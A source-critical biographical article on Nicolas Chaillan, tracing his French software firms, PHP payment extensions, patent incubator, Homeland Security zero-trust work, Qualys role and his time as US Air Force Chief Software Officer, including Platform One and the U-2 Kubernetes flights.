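# Nicolas Chaillan: from French software entrepreneur to first US Air Force Chief Software Officer

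## Software companies in France and the move to the United States, 1999–2016

Nicolas Chaillan (born 3 August 1984 in Marseille) is a software entrepreneur and the first Chief Software Officer of the United States Air Force. He started his first company in France in 1999, at 15, and ten years later ran a firm in Lyon that wrote software for touch-screen tables. He moved to New York in 2010 and later to Washington. He joined the Department of Homeland Security in 2016. In March 2018 he joined the security company Qualys, then left it for the Department of Defense. The Air Force made him Chief Software Officer in May 2019, and he resigned publicly on 2 September 2021.

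Most published accounts of the years before 2016 trace back to Chaillan himself. PHP's *Nicolas Chaillan*, a profile on the website of the web programming language PHP, matches LaunchRock's *Nicolas Chaillan, Strategic Advisor*, his page on a marketplace for startup advice, almost word for word. He very likely supplied both. Several of the same phrases recur in GovExec's *Nicolas Chaillan*, a biography from his time at Homeland Security, and in the press release announcing his hiring by Qualys (2018). The magazine profiles from his Air Force years rest on interviews with him. The five texts that say he founded a company at 15 are therefore closer to one source than to five independent ones. Some documents have other origins, including the release logs of PHP's extension library, a Microsoft post about one of his products and two short news items from Washington. They deserve more weight but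 cover only small parts of the story. None of the biographies cites a French company register or a French newspaper.

### A childhood game and a company at 15

According to the profile on the PHP site, Chaillan began teaching himself to program at seven, and at 11 he made an educational game for the PC and sold its code. *Making an Impact*, an interview he gave to The CEO Magazine at 37, puts the game at age 12 and the price at 50,000 French francs.

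The magazine converted the 50,000 francs paid for the child's game to "roughly US$54,000", which appears too high. At the fixed rate of 6.55957 French francs to the euro, the price was about €7,600, and at mid-1990s exchange rates it was worth perhaps $8,000 to $10,000. The magazine's figure is close to the value of 50,000 Swiss francs in 2021, so the conversion may have used Swiss francs by mistake. Neither account names the game or its buyer.

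Sources give two names for the company Chaillan founded in 1999. In May 2009 he answered questions for Microsoft's *Startup of the Day*, a blog series on young firms. He called the company SOFTAKT and described it as an "international communication agency" that worked in eight countries, developing software and websites, handling search-engine listing, marketing and hosting, and carrying out audits. Later biographies call the company he founded at 15 WORLDAKT and do not mention SOFTAKT.

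Chaillan's developer account at PECL, PHP's extension library, is titled *CHAILLAN Nicolas* and lists worldakt.com as its homepage next to a note that probably dates from 2002 or 2003, so WORLDAKT is not a late invention. He may have renamed the company, or he may have run two sister firms and mentioned whichever suited the occasion; he later chaired a group called Holding AKT. The founding date of "in 1999, at 15" is possible, but only in the last five months of that year, because Chaillan turned 15 on 3 August 1999.

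Chaillan told Microsoft that he had been the youngest chief executive in France. His later GovExec biography makes the weaker claim that he was "one of France's youngest entrepreneurs", which is hard to check. The usual wording is that he "is recognized" as such, but it does not say by whom.

### Payment extensions for PHP

PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers and builds pages as visitors request them. Rasmus Lerdorf, a Danish-Canadian programmer, released the first version in 1995, when Chaillan was ten. Chaillan is one of many hundreds of people who have since added to the language.

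His best-documented work is in PECL, a public library of add-ons that give PHP new functions. Chaillan is the lead maintainer of two of these extensions, and he was 18 at the time of all their releases. The first, *spplus*, connects a website to SPPLUS, the online payment system of the French bank Caisse d'Épargne, and had a single release, version 1.0, on 9 November 2002. The second, *cybermut*, does the same for Crédit Mutuel's CyberMut system. He released it on 11 May 2003 and updated it on 3 June.

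An extension of this kind lets a shop's own code send a purchase to the bank's payment system and check the response, which was useful to a French web shop in 2002. The extension was small, with each download under four kilobytes. Chaillan described his work modestly on his PECL account, writing that he was "helping out spplus", planned to help with some other packages, and was translating documentation into French.

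Chaillan's *User Information* page on PEAR, a separate library of ready-made components for PHP, shows developer rights dated 26 September 2003 and zero bug fixes. That count covers only PEAR's own bug tracker, so it would miss translation or work on PHP itself.

The biographies describe this work in grander terms. According to the GovExec text, he became a "very early pioneer" of PHP at 16, which would be 2000 or 2001. Qualys dated his contributions from 2002, which fits the release log. By either date, PHP was at least five years old and in its fourth major version. Qualys also described SPPLUS and Cybermut as the first payment solution developed for PHP. This is doubtful, since early releases of PHP 4, from 2000, already included functions for American payment services such as CyberCash and Verisign's Payflow Pro. The extensions may well have been the first for these two French banks.

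Chaillan maintained two PHP extensions and helped with documentation, but he did not create the language, although some readers believe he did. WashingtonExec's *A Conversation with Nicolas Chaillan, Chief Software Officer at U.S. Air Force* (2019) introduced him with a list of occupations that ends "inventor and pioneer of the computer language PHP". "Inventor" is probably a separate item in the list, but a hasty reader will attach it to PHP.

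### AFTER-MOUSE.COM and the touch table

Chaillan told Microsoft that the idea for his next business came to him in New York on 24 December 2008, when he first saw Microsoft Surface. The name now belongs to a line of tablets and laptops, but Surface was then a table with a computer inside and a screen for a top. Several people could touch it at once, and it could recognise objects that carried a small printed tag. Microsoft sold the table to businesses, which needed software for it.

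AFTER-MOUSE.COM wrote that software to order for the table and for touch screens running Windows 7. Its estate-agency program, Immo'Touch, let clients browse properties by touch, add the promising ones to a basket and send the selection to a mobile phone. Resto'Touch let restaurant guests look at dishes before ordering and consult a virtual sommelier. Health'Touch displayed a three-dimensional human body that doctors could use to explain a diagnosis.

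*AFTER-MOUSE.COM and nsquared partner toward more tactile innovation* (2009), a press release from April of that year, describes AFTER-MOUSE.COM as a simplified joint-stock company with capital of €100,000 and a subsidiary of SOFTAKT, which suggests that the older firm was still trading after ten years. It announced a partnership with nsquared, a Sydney software company that would supply development, design and research to Chaillan's project teams. The partners forecast combined revenues of €10 million within five years, but no later account mentions the forecast.

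A month later Chaillan told Microsoft that he had 20 employees, including seven developers and four designers, though elsewhere in the same interview he said "soon 20 employees". The company was based in Lyon, and he said it was also established in Britain, Belgium, Switzerland, Italy, Morocco, the United States and Argentina. With so few staff, it probably had no more than a representative or a reseller in most of those countries.

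He had one application for FNAIM, the French federation of estate agents, which was to be tried in ten large agencies, and three prototypes, for travel agents, shops and restaurants. A bigger order followed in October, when the company announced in *Internity and AFTER-MOUSE.COM* (2009) that the phone retailer Internity would put Surface tables in its French shops. When a customer set a phone down on the table, its specifications would open beside it, and a loyalty card would open the customer's account. The company said it would put one table in each of five shops, though its announcement lists six. The same month, it announced what it called the first card-payment system for Surface and showed it in a video of a simulated payment. It had already made a similar claim in August.

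All of this is the company's own publicity, but Microsoft backed up part of it. Microsoft's *An immersive experience for homebuilders on Surface*, which the blog index in Ha (2010), *Microsoft PixelSense Blog*, dates to 29 April 2010, calls AFTER-MOUSE.COM a "Surface Strategic Partner". The post describes a working program that let a property developer show buyers photographs, maps and a 3D model they could walk through and customise. Microsoft was trying to sell Surface tables, so it had reason to praise the firms that wrote software for them, and at least one other developer, Vectorform, held the same title. The post is still good evidence that AFTER-MOUSE.COM existed, had a product and had a real relationship with Microsoft, though it does not show how much the company sold.

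### New York, Washington and the patent business

Chaillan moved to New York in 2010. He has said little about why, and in White's interview in *Nicolas Chaillan* he mentions the move only briefly before discussing his government work. He kept AFTER-MOUSE.COM, and the PHP profile, which dates from 2015 or later, lists him as chief executive of five businesses at once: AFTER-MOUSE.COM, anyGuest.com, Wait List Ordering, Genome.care and an incubator, AKT IP Ventures.

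He told The CEO Magazine that he liked to invent something, build a prototype and sell it, "because I hate growing sales". Someone else could then run the business. This helps explain why his biography includes so many companies, several of which have left almost no trace. The biographies list anyGuest.com and another firm, Cyber Revolution, among his main ventures without describing what either one sold.

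From 2014 he applied the same method to other people's patents. According to the GovExec biography, he founded Nesting Partners that year to build companies around patents and sell them within ten to fifteen months. AKT IP Ventures, which also started in 2014, did this on a slightly longer schedule and may be the same operation under another name.

According to the Washington news site Technical.ly, an inventor gave up ownership of a patent in exchange for equity in a new company. The incubator supplied money, designers, developers and a sales team over an 18-month programme that was meant to end in a sale. Chaillan wrote in an answer on LaunchRock that "we don't buy patents, we give equity in exchange of the IP". In another answer, he said he worked with many "patent trolls", firms that hold patents in order to sue over them, and offered them an alternative to litigation.

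Bisnow's *What To Do With Your Patent?* reported the incubator's move from New York to Washington and linked its pitch to the courts. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down patents on a computer program for reducing risk in financial transactions, and software patents became riskier to hold. The timing made some sense, because a patent that might not survive a lawsuit could still be worth something as the basis of a product. By early 2015 the incubator had launched five companies and planned up to 15 more.

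In April 2015, Chaillan announced a $20 million fund to pay for them. The announcement, carried by VentureBeat, described the fund as "targeted", meaning that $20 million was the amount he hoped to raise. The PHP profile likewise says he founded Incubation Partners "in order to raise" the money. Technical.ly, however, described an investment fund "growing with a $20 million portfolio", which suggests that the money had already been raised. The same article credits the incubator with 170 "ventures", whereas the announcement gave 170 as the number of software "deployments".

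Chaillan probably did not raise the full $20 million, and may have raised none of it. He told a LaunchRock user that he had built his own fund, and described it as already operating. But none of these accounts includes an investor, a closing date or a sum received, and in 2016 he took a government job. The GovExec biography from his Homeland Security years still lists the fund, again as "targeted". The 2018 Qualys release and later magazine profiles omit it, although he would ordinarily have mentioned raising $20 million.

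### Twelve companies and 180 products

Nearly every later profile of Chaillan gives the number of companies he founded, usually as 12, but the accounts are inconsistent. He told The CEO Magazine that he created his twelfth company after he left Homeland Security. The GovExec biography, written while he was still there, already gives the number as "more than 12". Accounts also differ on what happened to the companies: Qualys wrote that he had founded 12, whereas he told White that he "ended up selling 12 companies". The only buyer named in these accounts is Qualys, which he says bought one of them.

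The product count is harder to believe, because more than 180 software products in eight years would mean a new one about every two weeks. According to the GovExec text, Chaillan "led and managed teams that developed and sold" the products. According to the Qualys release, he "created and sold" them himself, to 45 Fortune 500 companies. WashingtonExec repeated both figures in 2019.

The announcement of the fund suggests a more ordinary explanation for the figure of 180 products. The 170 "deployments" of 2015, which included licences and asset sales, look like an earlier version of the same count. If a touch-table program adapted for another client counts as a new product, a busy custom-software firm could easily reach 180. The 45 large customers remain unnamed, and the two customers his company named in 2009, FNAIM and Internity, were both French.

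Chaillan was on his eleventh company, by his own count, at the time of the 2015 Paris attacks. He has said the attacks were his reason for turning to public service.

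## Homeland Security and Qualys, 2016–2018

### The Paris attacks and citizenship

On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in Paris, most of them at the Bataclan concert hall. Chaillan had lived in the United States for about five years. In a March 2021 Snyk podcast interview, *Implementing DevSecOps Transformation With Nicolas Chaillan*, he recalled the attack on "the theater" and said he had wanted to see how he could make a difference. In another podcast, *Innovating at the Speed of Relevance*, he said he did not want to "do another stupid mobile application again".

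The interviews that give this motive date from 2021 or later. Neither his Homeland Security biography nor the 2018 Qualys press release gives a reason, though such texts rarely do. The timing fits, and his story barely changes between interviews, though in one he had just started his eleventh company and in another he had just sold a company. The $20 million fund he announced in April 2015 may also have played a part. If it never raised the full amount, he had less to give up, but he does not connect the fund to his decision in these interviews.

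Citizenship made the move possible, since federal agencies rarely hire non-citizens. Chaillan told The CEO Magazine that he applied to the Department of Homeland Security one month after he became an American. According to Nextgov's *The Air Force’s First Software Chief Stepped Down*, an interview from October 2021, he became a citizen within months of the attacks. The notes to a 2022 episode of the podcast Adopting Zero Trust put it about six years earlier, so both sources point to 2016. That is about as early as someone who arrived in 2010 could normally have qualified, because most immigrants must first spend five years as permanent residents.

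### Two posts at Homeland Security

According to the GovExec biography, Chaillan joined the department in 2016 as chief architect of Cyber.gov. Cyber.gov was a planned security architecture for all civilian departments and agencies that use .gov addresses. A security architect decides which checks a network needs and how they fit together, and other people usually build the system.

He then became a cybersecurity adviser at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of Homeland Security that deals with hurricanes, floods and other disasters. He advised the deputy administrator for Protection and National Preparedness, whose directorate helps states and cities prepare for such events. The biography gives his title as senior adviser in the heading but special adviser in the text.

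The same biography says he contributed "actively" to the Cybersecurity Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST was revising the framework in 2017 and accepted comments from anyone, so his contribution could have been large or very small.

Later biographies mostly omit FEMA but keep the title of special adviser. A 2021 biography published by the software company Grafana Labs lists him as chief architect of Cyber.gov and special adviser on cybersecurity, and names only Homeland Security as the employer for both jobs, so a reader would assume that he advised the whole department. When he described the work to The CEO Magazine, he talked about hackers trying to get into power grids and the water supply. Private companies and local utilities own most of those systems, so his description sounds closer to the preparedness job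 than to designing .gov networks.

A press release from the software company Exovera (2022), which had just appointed him to its advisory board, places him in a third part of the department, its research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate. The directorate did sponsor work on zero trust. A report on the concept by Uttecht, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, had a programme manager from the directorate, but its acknowledgements do not name Chaillan.

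None of these offices was the obvious home for Cyber.gov. Manfra (2018), a senior Homeland Security official, told a House committee that the National Protection and Programs Directorate led the department's work on cyber and physical infrastructure and worked with agencies to protect civilian networks. That directorate became the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later in 2018. None of Chaillan's biographies places him there. One guess is that he worked on Cyber.gov from the research directorate, which would explain Exovera's version.

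### How zero trust works

Chaillan's later accounts present his Homeland Security work mainly as a zero-trust project. Zero trust's slogan is "Never Trust, Always Verify", which NIST's *Zero Trust Cybersecurity* uses as a title. The idea predates 2016. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, popularised the term in 2010, and Google had been publishing descriptions of its own version since 2014.

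The older approach is perimeter defence, which puts the main checks at the edge of the network. For example, an employee working from home who wants to open a budget file enters a password, and her laptop connects to the office through an encrypted tunnel. From then on, the laptop counts as part of the office network, and the file server accepts her request largely because it comes from inside. An intruder who has stolen her password gets the same access and can try one server after another, which security specialists call lateral movement.

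In 2016, one of Homeland Security's main defences for civilian agencies was a perimeter system, EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated. According to a department statement in Intelligence Community News' *DHS responds to release of Cybersecurity National Action Plan*, it detected and blocked known threats and was due to cover every civilian agency by the end of that year. Such a system is much less effective against someone who logs in with a real employee's password.

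Under zero trust, the same request for the budget file goes through more steps:

1. The request reaches a gateway in front of the file, called a policy enforcement point, which refuses everything by default.
2. An identity service confirms who the employee is, with a password and a second proof such as a smart card.
3. Another check confirms that the laptop is registered with the agency, has its latest security updates and shows no sign of infection.
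4. Software compares the request with written rules on whether someone in her job may open this file, from this place and at this time.
5. If all the checks succeed, the gateway opens an encrypted connection to that file only. Monitoring continues, and suspicious behaviour, such as a sudden mass download, ends the session.

If she then wants a payroll record, the checks start again. A stolen password alone fails at the second or third step, and an intruder who passes every step reaches only one file. Chaillan stressed this benefit at an online event in July 2021, saying that a full zero-trust architecture should "limit internal lateral movement at every level of an agency", MeriTalk reported. He named micro-segmentation, which divides a network into many small compartments, as one of two foundations. Security Boulevard's *Adopting Zero Trust With Nicolas Chaillan* (2022) gives an example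 from his podcast conversation: Iran had got into federal systems a decade earlier, and zero trust would have kept the intruders from moving around inside.

The rules in the fourth step matter as much as the technology. In *The Road to Zero Trust (Security)* (2019), the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, discussed Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the National Security Agency in 2013. The board argued that zero-trust rules would have stopped him from collecting such a wide range of files, because his administrator's account gave him blanket access. But a zero-trust gateway would still have let him through unless the agency had also written narrow rules for its administrators, who need to reach many systems to do their work.

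### Cyber.gov and the claim to be first

Chaillan told Nextgov that he had designed the first federal zero-trust implementation "at any kind of scale", years before the government made zero trust a standard. Exovera more cautiously describes the system as "among the largest and most comprehensive" in the government. But Chaillan told The CEO Magazine that the first large-scale implementation was the Air Force's Cloud Native Access Point, which came several years later. His two claims are hard to reconcile unless Cyber.gov was designed but never deployed on a large scale.

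That is probably what happened. In the GovExec biography, from about 2017, he "was designing" the architecture. The March 2018 Qualys announcement described him as the designer of an architecture that "mitigates cyber threats", as if it were already running. Chaillan has been more modest at times. In *Innovating at the Speed of Relevance*, he said that he "kind of pushed zero trust at the time", and that it was a little too early for the government.

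In 2024 he told Kinsella, in *Ask Sage’s Nicolas Chaillan on moving the DOD to zero trust*, that he had been trying to bring in an architecture that people could deploy, with a list of tools and inexpensive ways to do it. "We were able to show exactly what could be done," he said. His account describes a blueprint and perhaps a demonstration. He also said moving to zero trust "was saving the teams a lot of money", which suggests that somebody used at least part of the architecture, but he did not name the teams.

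Homeland Security appears to have published nothing about Cyber.gov, whether a plan, budget, contract, closing report or list of participating agencies. In 2021 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, posted its draft zero-trust strategy on a site with a cyber.gov address. Nothing on the site links the strategy to Chaillan's project, and a government cybersecurity team would probably choose that address anyway.

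The draft is better evidence of how little the agencies had adopted by then. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2021) set the goal of moving agencies towards "a shared baseline of early zero trust maturity" and warned that the change would take several years. OMB would have had little reason to aim for an early stage if the civilian government had been running a common zero-trust system since 2017. One agency could still have run a smaller pilot.

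Chaillan later gave a technical reason why such a project is difficult. He argued in *Innovating at the Speed of Relevance* that an organisation should have a single kind of policy enforcement point. If each team builds its own, every team has to trust checks it cannot see, which is no longer zero trust. Cyber.gov was meant for dozens of departments and agencies with their own budgets and security staff, and getting them all to accept one gateway would have taken far more than 18 months.

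### When he left the department

Chaillan told The CEO Magazine that he spent 18 months at Homeland Security and that "my term ended right when Donald Trump started". Trump took office on 20 January 2017, which would put Chaillan's start in July 2015, four months before the Paris attacks that he gives as his reason for joining.

Washington Technology's *DHS vet Chaillan joins Qualys as federal CTO*, published in March 2018, gives a different end date. It reports that he was special adviser "in addition to the chief architect role for almost one year until January", which puts his departure in January 2018, a year into the Trump administration.

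Most of this is consistent if the "almost one year" covers only the adviser's post. Chaillan would have joined in mid-2016 as chief architect, moved to FEMA in early 2017 and left in January 2018, about 18 months in all. The Cyber.gov job would have ended when Trump took office, but he would have stayed at the department. The past tense in the GovExec biography he used while at FEMA supports this reading.

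It is unclear when Chaillan started at FEMA. According to CINA's *Daniel Kaniewski*, a profile from a research centre at George Mason University, the Senate confirmed Kaniewski as deputy administrator for Protection and National Preparedness on 14 September 2017. If Chaillan arrived early that year, he worked for an acting official for several months. If he arrived with Kaniewski, he held the post for about four months, and the "almost one year" must refer to something else. Without personnel records, January 2018 is the most reliable date, because a trade publication reported it within weeks and Chaillan had no obvious reason to get it wrong.

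### Qualys and the twelfth company

Qualys is a California company whose software scans customers' computers to list what is on them and find known security flaws. It announced on 26 March 2018 that Chaillan had joined as federal chief technology officer, in charge of strategy and product development for government customers. About a month earlier, it had hired Bill Solms to lead its federal division. Chaillan's post covered only the federal business, though he has since described himself as "the CTO at Qualys".

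His government experience was useful to Qualys. The company's government product was on the approved tools list for Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a Homeland Security programme that helps agencies see what is on their networks. He stayed only a few months before the Department of Defense recruited him.

Chaillan told The CEO Magazine that he created his twelfth company after leaving Homeland Security, sold it to Qualys within six months and became chief technology officer at the firm "that bought my company". If he left the department in January 2018, he had less than three months to found the company, build something and sell it. That is possible for a small piece of software, and he may have started earlier.

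Qualys did not mention an acquisition when it announced Chaillan's appointment. Edwards (2018), who covered the appointment for the trade site GovConWire and listed several of his companies, did not mention one either. Qualys' *Form 8-K* (2018), which reported its first-quarter results, names one new acquisition, the software of a Singapore firm called 1Mobility.

The acquisitions note in Qualys' *Form 10-K* for 2018 is more detailed and covers both 2017 and 2018. In 2017, Qualys bought assets from Nevis Networks for $5.8 million and NetWatcher for $7.7 million. In 2018, it bought the assets of 1Mobility for $4.0 million and the container-security firm Layered Insight for $13.4 million. The note also includes the January 2019 purchase of assets from Adya for $1 million in cash plus later payments. None of these firms appears in Chaillan's biographies.

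Qualys's accounts make it unlikely that it bought another business in 2017 or 2018. When one company buys another, it records as goodwill whatever it pays above the value of the identifiable assets. Qualys's goodwill rose by $5.676 million in 2018, exactly the amount from 1Mobility and Layered Insight. The 2017 increase also matches the goodwill from that year's two named deals. However, buying software alone would not add goodwill, and Qualys could have left out a very small purchase. Since it did report the Adya deal, any payment to Chaillan's company was probably well under $1 million.

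Prevent Breach is the most likely candidate for the twelfth company. The GovExec biography and the 2018 coverage of his appointment do not list it among his companies, but by 2021 the Grafana Labs biography lists it among those he founded, without naming a price, product or customer. CDO Magazine's *Prevent Breach CTO* (2023) introduced him as its chief technology officer, so he was still using the name five years after the supposed sale. Qualys may have bought a program from Prevent Breach and left him the company, or he may have sold a different company that he has not named.

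## Chief Software Officer: building shared software for the Air Force, 2018–2021

### The hiring and the new office

The Department of Defense hired Chaillan from Qualys in August 2018 as a highly qualified expert, a fixed-term appointment for outside specialists that bypasses the normal federal hiring process. According to FedScoop's *Air Force software chief Nic Chaillan resigns*, he first advised on cloud security in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's central staff. He later led DevSecOps work for the department's chief information officer. He also helped prepare the department's *DoD Enterprise DevSecOps Reference Design* (2019), whose signature page places him under a different official, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The two offices ran the DevSecOps initiative jointly, which may explain the difference.

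Chaillan told The CEO Magazine that the central staff hands projects to one of the services rather than running them itself. His initiative needed a home, he said, and "that's when they created my office". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in June 2019 that he had started as Chief Software Officer in May. It listed the job among several that the Air Force had recently created to use its data better and write software faster, so his initiative was probably not the only reason for the post. The post was part of the Air Force's acquisition office, which Will Roper headed as assistant secretary, and Chaillan continued to co-lead the department-wide initiative.

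Chaillan's job was mostly to advise and persuade, although his title suggests command over the Air Force's software. He passed technical lessons between software teams and helped programmes write contracts that allowed frequent releases. Federal News Network describes him as guiding programmes through the change and setting up new approval processes. Neither account mentions a power to fund programmes or make them change their methods, and money later became one of his main complaints. Programme executive officers ran the programmes, and separate security officials approved their systems. Even at Platform One, the shared service most closely linked with him, the director was an Air Force lieutenant colonel. Platform One's *Grogu's guide to devsecops*, a staff handbook named after a Star Wars character, gives that director the "decision authority" and Chaillan the technical vision.

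He had more influence over standards. In his October 2020 briefing, *How did the Department of Defense move to Kubernetes and Istio?*, Chaillan (2020) wrote that the department had "mandated" standard containers and Kubernetes. The reference design is closer to guidance, and its scope excludes policy and acquisition. But programmes had a good reason to follow it, because they could then reuse security approvals that others had already obtained.

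Brig. Gen. Michael Schmidt, who ran the Air Force's communications, intelligence and network programmes, said in June 2019 that Chaillan called programme managers almost daily for updates and to give advice. One programme was Unified Platform, a system for the military's cyber units. Its planned minimum viable product had grown until it was "almost unobtainable". Chaillan asked what the team really needed in it, then worked through the answer "with a thousand stickies on the wall", Schmidt said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Schmidt called the hiring one of the best moves the Air Force had made. He was speaking about a month after Chaillan took the post, and he did not say how much smaller the product became or whether users got it sooner.

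### From staged deliveries to DevSecOps

The Pentagon traditionally bought software much as it bought hardware. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes this "waterfall" approach in *Software Acquisition* (2023). Officials set the requirements before programmers begin, and the contractor usually delivers one complete program at the end. Users have little say during development, and if their needs change, the program may cost more and arrive later.

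DevSecOps is one of a family of methods called Agile, in which a team delivers a small working version early and keeps improving it. The team may release new versions every few days or every two to three months. DevSecOps brings the security staff and the people who run the finished program into the same cycle. The reference design divides the cycle into nine phases, from planning to monitoring, with security checks in each. Under the older method, teams often treated security as an afterthought, and a basic flaw found in a nearly finished program is expensive to fix.

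The method suits some software better than others. According to the Department of Defense design, a mature web application can update itself without human intervention, but some tests for a weapon system are hard to automate fully. A faulty update to a weapon system can also do more harm than one to a website, since an error in flight controls could kill the crew.

The Air Force was already using DevSecOps when Chaillan took office. Its first software factory, Kessel Run in Boston, had started in 2017, and at least three others were running: Kobayashi Maru for space systems, Bespin for business systems and LevelUP for Unified Platform. His 2020 briefing lists 15, including Platform One, and Air & Space Forces Magazine counted 17 five years after Kessel Run began. His main contribution was a common set of tools, so that each factory did not have to build its own and get it approved.

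### A code change on Platform One

That common set of tools became Platform One. GovCIO Media & Research's *Platform One Tackles Next Phase in Software Delivery* (2025) dates it to 2018, before Chaillan took his Air Force post. It seems to have grown out of LevelUP, because a training slide in his 2020 briefing still refers to the "LevelUP DevSecOps tech stack". By September 2021 it had about 200 staff, most of them contractors. According to the handbook, more than 20 contracts and companies supported it, and managers deliberately mixed the companies' employees within teams.

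Platform One offered software teams two main services. Party Bus was a shared environment in which a small team could write, test and run its program. It cost $2,000 per user per month in 2020. Big Bang was a package of tools for a large programme that needed its own environment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Nicolas Chaillan on Pentagon's Platform One*, Chaillan estimated in July 2020 that a programme would need about $12.5 million and a year to build such an environment on its own. A ten-person team on Party Bus would have paid $240,000 a year, but the two prices are not directly comparable because his estimate was for bigger teams that often needed classified systems.

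Suppose a team on Party Bus maintains an aircrew scheduling program, and one of its developers fixes an error that books the same pilot on two flights. The reference design and Platform One's documents show what would happen to her fix.

She sends the new code to a shared repository, where software searches it for passwords left in by mistake and a colleague reviews it. The pipeline, an automated sequence of steps, then turns the code into a working program, tests each part and scans it for known kinds of weakness. One of the tests should try to book a pilot twice and check that the program blocks the second booking.

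Next the pipeline packs the program into a container, using an approved base from Iron Bank, Platform One's library of containers. Public libraries offer ready-made containers for databases, web servers and other common software. Iron Bank's process adjusts their settings to meet military security rules, scans them and adds a digital signature that reveals later tampering. According to Platform One's security documentation, Iron Bank rebuilds and rescans its containers every 12 hours to pick up new fixes. It is unclear how many containers it held in October 2020, because Chaillan's briefing lists more than 130 on one slide, more than 170 on another and 172 on a third.

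The new container then goes into a test environment that resembles the live one, where the pipeline checks its performance under load and tests it for security holes. The pipeline does not deploy a container that fails a required check.

If it passes, Kubernetes starts the new container beside the old one, moves users to it and shuts the old one down, so nobody loses access. Kubernetes can also switch back if the new version has problems, restart a container that crashes and add copies when many people log in at once. A second container, called a sidecar, runs next to each program. It encrypts the program's traffic, checks the identity of other containers that try to connect and keeps a log, so the developer doesn't have to write code for these tasks.

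### A continuing authority to operate

Under the usual rules, her fix might still have waited months for approval. An ordinary authority to operate covers a system as it was when officials examined it, so a change can require another review. Platform One had a continuous authority to operate, which covers the platform, the process for releasing software and the team that uses them. An update released through the approved process does not need a new authority.

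The scheduling program would still need human approval before its first release. Platform One's chief information security officer signs this approval, called a Certificate to Field, after checking the program against a list of security criteria, most of which the pipeline tests automatically. Major changes need another full review. FedScoop wrote that software built on Platform One could be "automatically authorized for use", which fairly describes routine updates but not first releases.

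The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*, written after Chaillan left, uses Party Bus as an example of the main case it covers. To qualify, a platform must already have an ordinary authority to operate, with no security finding rated "high" or "very high". Outside testers must try to break into it within 90 days and then once a year. The department's chief information security officer grants the continuous authority and can revoke it. The long review therefore applies mainly to the platform rather than to every update to every program on it.

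Approvals also carried over from one system to another less easily than Chaillan suggested. In 2020 he wrote that Iron Bank's containers had "DoD-wide reciprocity", meaning that the whole department would accept their approval. According to Iron Bank's documentation, each programme that uses a container must still put it through the normal process. The programme can reuse Iron Bank's scan results, which should shorten the review.

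### The U-2 tests

Most of this technology came from commercial data centres, and Chaillan wanted to show that it could also run on weapons. In 2019, at KubeCon, a Kubernetes conference in San Diego, he presented tests on a laboratory set-up of F-16 systems. The Air Force then moved on to the U-2, a spy plane that first flew in 1955.

On 22 September 2020, a U-2 from Beale Air Force Base in California flew with Kubernetes on board. According to the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Federal Lab achieves flight with Kubernetes*, the software combined the power of four flight-certified computers to run machine-learning programs without harming the aircraft's flight or mission systems. The flight showed that modern software could run alongside an old aircraft's existing systems, though not that it made the aircraft better at its job.

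Chaillan told The CEO Magazine that his team had put Kubernetes on the U-2 and flown it within 12 days. He did not say when the 12 days began or whether they included safety clearance, and the Air Force's account does not give the preparation time.

The next test was a software update in flight. C4ISRNET's *The Air Force updated the software on one of its oldest aircraft* (2020) first dated it to the September flight, then corrected the date to 18 October. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Performs First Ever Code Change On A Flying U-2* (2020) gives 16 October, which is more likely because Roper announced the update on Monday 19 October and said it had taken place on "Friday", the 16th.

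Kubernetes made two changes during that flight. The first started a container that wrote text and the time to a file, and the second installed improved software for recognising targets. The Aviationist pointed out that starting a new container is closer to a configuration change than to rewriting code, and that the Air Force had not said how large the update was. The flight showed that new software could reach an aircraft and start running in mid-air. Defense Daily reported that the target-recognition software came from Sandia Labs and that its container kept it from affecting anything else on the plane. This separation is probably more useful to the Air Force than the speed, because a team can then change one program without worrying about the others.

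On 15 December 2020, an AI program aboard a U-2 carried out specific tasks that the pilot would otherwise have done. It worked alongside a human in a prepared scenario against another computer program. The Air Force had already flown machine-learning programs that September. In a photo caption, it described the U-2 flight as the first time artificial intelligence had flown aboard an American military aircraft, which is accurate only if it means AI doing part of the crew's work. One staged flight is also little evidence of how the program would cope with a real opponent.

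The U-2 Federal Laboratory, a unit of Air Combat Command at Beale, did the work. Its technical director was Jesse Angle, and Sixteenth Air Force's *U-2 Federal Lab Achieves Flight with Kubernetes* names Jeannine Abira as the laboratory's head of mathematics and algorithms. The Air Force quoted Chaillan calling the September flight "a critical milestone" but credited the laboratory. The CEO Magazine wrote that he "pushed for" in-flight updates, which is probably a fair description of his part. Lockheed Martin, which builds the U-2, flew a separate Kubernetes test in November, according to Janes (2020), so the technique did not depend on a single team.

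### The Cloud Native Access Point

The Cloud Native Access Point is a gateway between the public internet and the military's cloud systems. Platform One built it as an alternative to the older Cloud Access Point of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks. A contractor working from home can use it on her own laptop. AppGate, a commercial program, runs the zero-trust checks on her and the laptop. If the laptop breaks the security rules, the gateway blocks it from more sensitive unclassified data but only audits it at the next lower sensitivity level.

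Chaillan presented the gateway as a move from "obsolete perimeter security principles" to zero trust, but Platform One's documentation calls it an "advanced perimeter firewall". Both descriptions are partly right, because the gateway stands at the edge of the network, as older defences do, but applies zero-trust rules there. The sidecars continue the checks inside the network.

The gateway became a working service, unlike the U-2 tests, and Platform One's users needed it to reach most of the tools that held sensitive data. The department published a reference design for it in July 2021, according to the cloud provider AWS. Air Combat Command tried it at Cape Canaveral in Florida, then prepared base-wide trials at Beale and at Hickam in Hawaii. The trials show that other parts of the military wanted the gateway, but not that it stopped attacks.

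### His figures and the audits

Chaillan told The CEO Magazine that "we're deploying to production 31 times a day", without specifying whether "we" meant Platform One or the whole Air Force. His 2020 briefing shows 43 programme offices in the wider software network. If they shared those deployments, each would average less than one a day. That is still very fast for the Pentagon, though a deployment can be as small as a one-line correction. The reference design recommends six measures of progress, including how often software fails in use and how quickly it recovers, and Chaillan gave a number for only one of them.

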